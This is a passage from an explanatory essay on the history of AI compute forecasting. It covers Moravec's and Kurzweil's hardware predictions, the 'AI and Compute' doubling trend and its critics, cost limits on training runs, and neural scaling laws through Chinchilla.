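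| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | Operations × bits per number | 1.7 years |

The last figure covers only three years. In that period, performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second in the 2020s, and Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023. Whether they were right depends heavily on numerical precision. Storing numbers in 16 bits or fewer instead of 32 makes them less exact, but chips can process them faster, and neural networks tolerate the rounding. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks 32-bit performance and notes that modern AI training typically uses lower precision, so real performance may be higher.

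The difference is large even on a single chip. Nvidia's H200 has a peak speed of 6.7 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI. At a 2025 price of $26,000, $1,000 buys 2.6 × 10¹² 32-bit operations a second. In 16-bit arithmetic, it buys about 3.8 × 10¹³, or fifteen times as much.

Epoch AI has also estimated what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter. It multiplies operations by the number of bits in each number, so dividing by 16 gives 16-bit operations. The average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ of these "bit-operations" a second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. For $1,000, in dollars of 2025:

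5.6 × 10¹¹ / 16 × 1,000 = 3.5 × 10¹³ operations a second in early 2023

1.4 × 10¹² / 16 × 1,000 ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³ operations a second at the end of 2025

| What $1,000 bought | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Compared with Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, 2025, 32-bit | 2.6 × 10¹² | 39 times too low | 3,900 times too low |
| Average AI chip, early 2023, 16-bit | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3 times too low | 290 times too low |
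| Average AI chip, end of 2025, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | Almost equal | 110 times too low |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 times higher | 57 times too low |

At 16 bits, then, Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. If price-performance kept growing at 49% a year, $1,000 began to buy 10¹⁴ operations a second during 2026. The comparison is rough, partly because Moravec rated whole computers by how fast they ran benchmark programs, while Epoch AI counts only the chip's peak speed and price. The newest Nvidia chips are also unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic, so dividing by 16 may overstate their 16-bit speed. On the other hand, $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 now, and Nvidia's prices include a high profit margin.

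The change to less precise arithmetic also contributed a lot to Moravec's success. A personal computer in 1997 did a little over 10⁸ instructions a second. Reaching 8.8 × 10¹³ by the end of 2025 meant doubling every 17 months, close to the 18 months in his middle scenario. With 32-bit arithmetic, the doubling time is 23 months. He had expected new kinds of component, such as single-electron transistors, to take over when ordinary ones reached their limits. Instead, chip makers built parallel processors for less exact arithmetic.

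Kurzweil's hardware forecast was much too optimistic. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 49% a year from the end of 2025, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations a second around the end of 2037, fourteen years later than he predicted. He had expected the yearly growth factor to rise to about 2.1 by 2023, but the GPUs in Epoch AI's 2006–2021 data improved by a factor of only 1.3 a year. Moravec's forecast was also easier to meet because his threshold was a hundred times lower. Prices don't show which threshold was the better estimate of the brain's computing power.

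### Supercomputers without the software

Supercomputers had already exceeded one estimate of the brain's speed, but none ran anything like human-level software. In the mid-1980s Moravec estimated that the brain does 10¹³ operations a second, and by the early 2000s several supercomputers were faster. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second.

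Moravec defended his forecast by arguing that these machines were not available for robotics work. The robotics company Seegrid was then building self-navigating vehicles with computers that did about 10⁹ operations a second, which by his numbers was the brainpower of a guppy. He had told Hanson in 1998 that the few millions spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, and that almost all the existing ones were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. If he was right, the supercomputers were hardly a test of his forecast, because nobody had spent years developing AI on them.

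Critics still disagree about what Moravec predicted. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec says that his 1988 book *Mind Children* projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano traced this date to a sentence about hardware, in which Moravec wrote that, at the current rate of improvement, a $10 million supercomputer would have the computing power of a human before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, cited a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. The writer known as Gwern added that Moravec's 1998 paper treated cheap hardware as a prerequisite for the research, not as a sign of its completion. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his earlier prediction by 1998, after ten more years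 of watching it look less likely.

The book's wording favours the critics, but Moravec's earlier dates did slip. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that engineers could close a millionfold gap in computing power in ten years, and that human equivalence might come by the next decade. At the end of the 1970s he thought a supercomputer could have enough power in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. Both estimates assumed that someone would pay for a very large machine. Once he dropped that assumption and based his forecasts on cheap computers, his date stayed in the 2020s.

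### Copying a brain

One possible way around the software problem was to copy the brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom examined what it would take to scan a brain, reconstruct its network of cells and simulate the result on a computer. In principle, this requires enough knowledge of the brain's parts but no theory of intelligence. The computing power needed depends on how much detail the simulation has to include. They estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of neurons that exchange electrical spikes, 10²² to include the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches, and 10²⁵ to add the chemistry of the cells. Most participants at their workshop thought the necessary level of detail lay within this range.

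Even the lowest of these figures is 10,000 times Moravec's estimate, which did not allow for simulating individual cells. The highest is seven orders of magnitude above the lowest. In the price trends that Epoch AI attributes to the roadmap, computing power per dollar rises tenfold every 5.6 to 7.7 years, so it would take 39 to 54 years to grow by that much. The exact requirement therefore mattered a great deal for emulation, although Bostrom had once written that it hardly mattered.

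### The software-limit argument

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) reduced the hardware argument to two premises. The first is that computing power exceeding the brain's will be cheap within several decades. The second is that once it is cheap, someone will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually accepted the first premise and disputed the second.

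In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) reported a link between better hardware and better AI, but a weak one in many fields. Faster computers had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets, but better software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. This comparison is suggestive at best, because there is no scale for measuring a billionfold improvement in intelligence.

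Sandberg's explanation was that AI needs inventions that have to come one after another. Researchers have to see the result of one experiment before planning the next, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. If so, progress will be slow and irregular however cheap computers become. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, reported that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck.

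Whether hardware or software is the bottleneck also affects what happens after human-level AI arrives. If it is hardware, the first such system will need about the largest computer its developers can afford, leaving little capacity to run copies. If it is software, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Suppose $1,000 buys enough computing power for one human-level system in 2025, but the software takes until 2045. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, $1,000 will by then run 256 copies. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive late but then advance very suddenly, leaving society little time to prepare. He thought the same could happen with brain emulation if neuroscience were the obstacle.

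Shulman later gave hardware more credit. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour applied to AI by only a few, so forecasters should give computing power "pride of place". He added that more computing power also helps researchers find better software, because they can run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, objected that a constant amount of labour still produces better algorithms every year, so slow growth in labour does not mean that algorithms contributed little. Mark Xu suggested that both could be right, because each algorithm improves with more computing power only up to a point, and a new algorithm raises that point. On this account, faster hardware brings steady progress only as long as researchers keep finding algorithms that can use it.

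### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves extended the case against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level software would require a scientific understanding of human thought, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. The more closely scientists study a system like the brain, the more specialised knowledge and new theory they need to explain it. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They expected that people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

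Kurzweil had bet Mitchell Kapor, a computing pioneer, $20,000 that an AI would pass as human by 2029, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. He replied to Allen and Greaves that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes of information after compression, and that about half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. Moravec had similarly reasoned in 1998 that the human genome has only a few billion bits to specify 100 billion neurons, so the brain starts out as largely regular structures, which learning then shapes.

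This is a good argument against the idea that programmers would have to write out the brain's contents piece by piece. It does not show that the design is easy to find, since a short program can take a very long time to discover. Moravec offered a limit on the search, estimating that evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including the failures. That is still a vast number of trials, and neither he nor Kurzweil could measure how quickly engineers were getting through their own trials.

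### Legg's forecast

On 31 December 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, again left his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged. The forecast was a log-normal distribution with a mode (the most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028, which is later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. If the wait is counted from the end of 2011, these figures imply a median of about 2027 and a 90% range of roughly 2020 to 2040. Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and would have learned nearly all of these abilities rather than being programmed with them.

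In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg traced his forecast to Kurzweil's 1999 book, which had convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use this growth would become more and more valuable. He kept Kurzweil's hardware trend but looked to learning algorithms, instead of brain scans, for the software. His date has hardly moved since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects AI that covers the full range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later.

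## 2012 to 2019: Training compute becomes the quantity to track

Legg had bet on learning algorithms that could use more computing power, and a good example appeared within a year. In autumn 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards.

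AlexNet's basic design was over twenty years old. Yann LeCun and others had trained smaller networks of the same kind to read handwritten digits around 1990. AlexNet's designers made improvements of their own and had far more labelled images, so computing power was not the only cause of their success, but it did limit the size of the network. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, too many to train in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so they split it across two. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reported that the experiments suggested faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results. Moravec had inferred from thirty years of uneven progress in machine vision that ability follows hardware. Researchers could now test the idea directly by training similar networks with more data and more compute.

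### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a program's error falls as it gets more training examples. Researchers at Bell Labs measured such curves long before AlexNet, to save computer time. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence*, wanted to know which programs were worth training on a large database without having to train them all. They assumed that error on new examples follows this formula:

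**error = a + b / nᶜ**

Here n is the number of training examples, and a is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They trained each program on small samples, fitted a, b and c, and extrapolated to the full database. On handwritten digits, the extrapolations were accurate enough to choose between networks.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft used learning curves to examine whether researchers should focus on algorithms or data. They trained four learning methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle", from the surrounding text. No one had to label examples because well-edited text already contains the right answers. Most such research at the time used a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and accuracy was still rising for all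 four methods, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in text. Adding text improved accuracy more than switching to a better method did.

The broadest measurements before 2020 came from the Chinese company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) divided training sets for several tasks into portions, each about twice the size of the last. They trained networks of many sizes on each portion and kept the network with the lowest error. In every task, error fell as a power law, meaning it was proportional to the number of training examples raised to a fixed negative exponent.

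| Task | Fitted exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.31 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.30 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.13 | About 200 times |
| Predicting text by character | −0.09 | About 1,600 times |
| Predicting text by word | −0.07 | Tens of thousands of times |

Theory for simpler learning problems gave exponents of −0.5 or −1, meaning that halving the error would take four times or twice as much data, respectively. Real networks improved much more slowly, but still predictably. Changing the network's design mostly shifted the whole error curve down without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues expected the power law to fail with very little data, when a network can do no better than guess, and with enough data, when it reaches an error that no amount of training can remove.

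Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size in one formula. In its simplest form, where n is the number of examples and m the number of parameters, it reads:

**error ≈ a / nᵅ + b / mᵝ + c**

If either n or m stays fixed, its term stops shrinking and eventually limits the gain from increasing the other. The formula, fitted to small networks on small datasets of images and text, predicted the error of larger ones fairly well. These experiments measured part of the link that Moravec had to assume, the part between resources and test error. Nobody knew how low the error would have to go before a system could do a scientist's job. Work on language models from 2020 onward added training compute to the formula.

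### "The Bitter Lesson"

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding its successes), argued from the history of AI that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually work best, by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes them. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. Sutton described similar reversals in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

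The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week, arguing in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity was still necessary but had moved elsewhere. AlexNet and its successors recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture largely because people designed their first layers to treat every part of the picture alike. People also choose the architecture for each task and assemble the training data. Sutton had cited the same layer design as an example of how little built-in structure modern networks need. The two disagreed about how much design a method can contain and still count as general, and Sutton's four examples, which he chose in hindsight, aren't enough to settle that.

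Brooks also pointed out that Moore's law was slowing. This was a problem for Sutton's explanation, which relied on the falling price of computation. But falling prices were no longer the main reason training runs were growing.

### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, charted the training compute of 15 systems, from AlexNet to DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The list also included image classifiers, translation systems, a speech recogniser and a program that played the video game *Dota 2*. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. They counted operations where they could and otherwise estimated from the hardware, usually assuming that GPUs ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the hardware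 method gives:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

"AI and Compute", published by OpenAI in 2018, estimated the compute used in the largest AI training runs since 2012, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. The line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, from 2012. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

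A later addendum extended the chart back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years before 2012, with little sign of the field's booms and busts. This seems to contradict Moravec, who said that the computing power of AI programs hardly grew between 1960 and 1990. But the chart has no systems between the perceptron of 1959, an early learning machine, and NETtalk, a speech program of the mid-1980s, so its trend line cannot show how compute changed between them.

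OpenAI attributed the growth after 2012 partly to specialised chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The post's figures for one project from 2016 show the proportions. Google's Neural Architecture Search, in which a program tried out 12,800 network designs, ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days. Compared with AlexNet:

400 times as many chips × 5 times as long × 2.7 times the speed per chip ≈ 5,400 times the compute

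Faster chips, the only part that Moore's law could explain, contributed a factor of 2.7.

Using more chips required new methods as well as money. Until 2014 most projects used one to eight GPUs, because few laboratories had the systems to train on more. From 2014 to 2016 the largest projects used 10 to 100, but splitting the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns. By 2017 researchers had found kinds of training that were easier to split across many chips. For example, a program that learns Go by playing against itself can play thousands of games at once.

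### Two readings of the same line

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years with proven hardware. According to Garfinkel's guest post for AI Impacts, *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Brockman also used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, thought the same data supported the opposite conclusion. People already had a rough idea of how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken 300,000 times as much compute, each increase in compute had produced less progress than they had supposed. And since compute could not keep growing at that rate, progress would soon slow. Garfinkel asked why people should view AI differently from other fields, such as drug development, where they usually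 treat rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign.

One possible answer is that AI might have a compute threshold. If a system needs about as much compute as a brain before it can learn what a person learns, disappointing returns below that level are weak evidence of what happens above it. Garfinkel accepted the logic but doubted that anyone could show both where the threshold was and that reaching it would be nearly enough. Even then, he wrote, faster growth in compute would only bring the crossing forward, perhaps from ten years to five, without making the threshold theory more likely to be true. His own argument depends on how accurately people judged progress, because anyone who had underestimated AI's improvement since 2012 had less reason to lower their estimate of the returns on compute.

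Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, compared the trend with such thresholds by multiplying estimates of the brain's speed by 18 years, roughly the time a person takes to grow up. With a figure based on Moravec's, the total was about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times as much. With the median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, it was about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the trend would reach in three and a half years. Carey was cautious about what would follow, since an AI might need far more experience than a child. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 300 years' worth of Go before it surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. Carey also argued that anyone who thought AGI was further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect it to be more than six years away.

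### When the money would run out

Carey then calculated how long anyone could afford the trend. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at about $10 million. Compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of a unit of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. From this he concluded that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The correct range is 1.05 to 1.3, which makes his dates a few months too late.) He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of gross domestic product (GDP). In orders of magnitude, the gaps were:

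log₁₀($20 billion / $10 million) = 3.3, or about 3.5 to 4.5 years

log₁₀($200 billion / $10 million) = 4.3, or about 5 to 6 years

If new chips made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years. Carey therefore estimated that it would last at most ten years, unless AI itself transformed the economy.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise with rental prices. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and cost about $450 on Google's chips. At the end of 2021 the trend called for a model of about a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost over $450 million. By June 2026, after 54 months and nearly 16 more doublings, the cost would be 60,000 times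 higher:

$450 million × 2^(54 / 3.4) ≈ $27 trillion

That is about the GDP of the United States. By May 2023, one training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by October 2024, as much as a peak year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would reach US GDP only five months later, and if it doubled every two years, only eleven months later.

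Assumptions about budgets also made little difference to when the trend would become unaffordable. Carey put Apollo's peak at about 0.5% of GDP, Epoch AI puts it at 0.8%, and Lohn and Musser used 2.2%. With costs doubling every 3.4 months, moving from the lowest figure to the highest delays that date by only about seven months. According to the CSET brief, by the end of 2025 one model on the trend would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and a tenfold error in the number of chips would have changed that date by only a year. Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow, but not stop, within two or three years, if it had not slowed already.

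### What happened after 2018

The trend broke at about the time OpenAI published it. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) estimated that the record for training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had taken in 2017. Staying on the trend in 2021 would have required a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing roughly $200 million to $1.5 billion.

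Lohn and Musser nonetheless wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. By their own figures, a model on the trend would have used 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when GPT-3 came out, over five times what GPT-3 used. A shortfall that size is easy to miss on a chart that covers many orders of magnitude. At tenfold growth a year, it also puts GPT-3 only about eight months behind the trend.

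The gap then widened. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's growth rate, the increase would have been more than 500,000 times, so Brockman's forecast of five more years was badly wrong. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, when a training run that kept up with the trend would have cost about a trillion dollars. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $170 million to $800 million.

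Carey, Garfinkel, and Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last. Growth was slower between 2018 and 2021, but it later sped up. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000 times in total. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and its training compute was almost as much as Carey's median estimate for simulating a brain for 18 years. The old trend would have reached that estimate around the start of 2022.

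Money and additional chips still account for most of the increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of a final training run rose about threefold a year up to 2022, whereas Carey's calculation implied a five- to eightfold annual rise. Because costs rose more slowly than that, the trend could outlast the limits that Carey and others had calculated. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* indicates that using more chips was probably the main cause of compute growth since 2018.

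### Why the estimates differ

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, applied OpenAI's estimation methods to more than a hundred systems and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Epoch AI later put growth since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, nearly the same rate. OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months was shorter mostly because it covered different systems and a different period.

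The end date had the largest effect. AlphaGo Zero was far ahead of its time, and a series that stops there looks much steeper than one that continues through the quiet years that followed. Here is the average doubling time from AlexNet to four later systems:

| Last system in the series | Training compute (FLOP) | Average doubling time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.3 months |
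| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4.7 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 months |

Starting from an earlier model also lowers the growth rate. A language model that Johns Hopkins University published in September 2010 used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. From that model to AlphaGo Zero, training compute doubled every 4.0 months on average.

With only fifteen systems on OpenAI's list, individual choices greatly affected the trend. The list included DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013, which used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet had a year earlier. DQN's low point near the beginning makes the trend steeper, as does AlphaGo Zero's high point at the end. In a line fitted to the twelve systems with published estimates, compute doubles every 3.3 months. Without DQN and AlphaGo Zero, it doubles every 4.1 months. OpenAI also left out important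 results that needed little compute, such as the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The work in that paper used about 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla and colleagues had another explanation for the steepness. They argued that around the end of 2015 large companies began a separate series of projects 10 to 100 times bigger than typical ones, and that compute within this series doubled only about every ten months. OpenAI fitted one line from ordinary projects to these larger ones, so its steady growth rate included a single jump in spending. Removing a jump of that size from the AlexNet-to-AlphaGo Zero comparison gives a doubling time of four to five months.

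The current estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year depends on similar choices. It covers only language models, and it begins in 2020, before the rapid growth that followed GPT-3. The record for training compute grew more slowly from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, doubling about every eight months.

Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the state of the art. McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026),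 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the loss of the company's models since 2023. By 机器之心's account, he explained that algorithms had improved so quickly that loss is now a much better measure of a model's ability than training compute. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning.

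## 2020 to 2022: Scaling laws for language models

Baidu's 2017 learning curves related error to the amount of training data, and OpenAI's 2018 chart tracked training compute without relating it to performance. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) related training compute to performance in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers to predict text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

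### Three power laws

Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the test text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%. When one resource was scarce and the others plentiful, loss fell as a power law in the scarce one:

| Scarce resource | Loss | Effect of ten times more |
|---|---|---|
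| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute in petaFLOPS-days, C, divided in the best way | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or about a million, times more compute. But the compute trend covered eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the top of their range.

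A model's proportions had little effect on its loss, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40. This supports Sutton's view that scale matters more than design, but only for design choices within the transformer. LSTMs, an older kind of network, predicted tokens early in a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

Developers could also use the laws to decide how to use more compute. The best model size grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Training should also stop early, with the loss still about 10% above where it would eventually settle.

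Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this advice could not hold at every scale. It increases data so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two curves cross at about 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They expected their laws to fail at or before that point. They also had no theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them. In 2025, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* still described why loss follows a power law as unclear.

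### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI publicly tested the advice in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest, GPT-3, had over 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. If a user put a few worked examples of a new task in the prompt, GPT-3 could often continue the pattern without further training, which GPT-2 mostly could not do.

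According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt included examples. On some tasks, but not all, GPT-3 beat systems trained specifically for them. Researchers at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came just from a larger model and more data.

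In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the writer Gwern recalls that many people were unimpressed by GPT-3 at first and scoffed at training so large a model for moderate gains in benchmark scores. Gwern drew the opposite conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020). According to this hypothesis, neural networks absorb data and compute, generalise better as their problems get harder, and show new abilities at scales that are trivial by global standards. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, which would cost about $1.6 million at the rental price Lohn and Musser used, $450 per petaFLOPS-day. If more compute was most of what AI needed, companies and governments could afford a great deal more of it.

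Moravec had also expected ability to follow computing power, but he had only a few decades of robotics and chess to go on. Gwern had a measured curve and a model that was 100 times larger than its predecessor and had not disappointed. The argument requires that loss keep falling as compute grows and that lower loss bring the abilities that matter. Kaplan and colleagues had evidence for the first requirement but left the second open, writing that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

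A sceptical post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, disputed the second step. It predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would more easily produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but the post expected little to come of this. This forecast did badly. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%.

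### Chinchilla

Developers followed Kaplan's advice and built larger models without using much more data. Google's rivals and Google's own laboratory, DeepMind, trained their largest models on roughly 300 billion tokens or fewer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) concluded that these models were far too big for the compute used to train them.

The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data. First they compared training curves to find which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the best model size for each. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results. The three methods found that the best model size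 grew as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use roughly three times as many parameters and three times as much data. By this rule, a model the size of GPT-3 needed about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

To test the rule, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Researchers who later measured algorithmic progress counted this change as a gain in efficiency, since developers got a better model from the same compute.

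The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a smaller experiment, those changes clearly helped by themselves. A cleaner test compared two models trained with 10²¹ FLOP each. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the optimal size under the new law, performed better than the one with 4.7 billion, close to the optimal size under Kaplan's law.

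### The Chinchilla formula

The formula has the same form as the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted in 2019:

**L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ**

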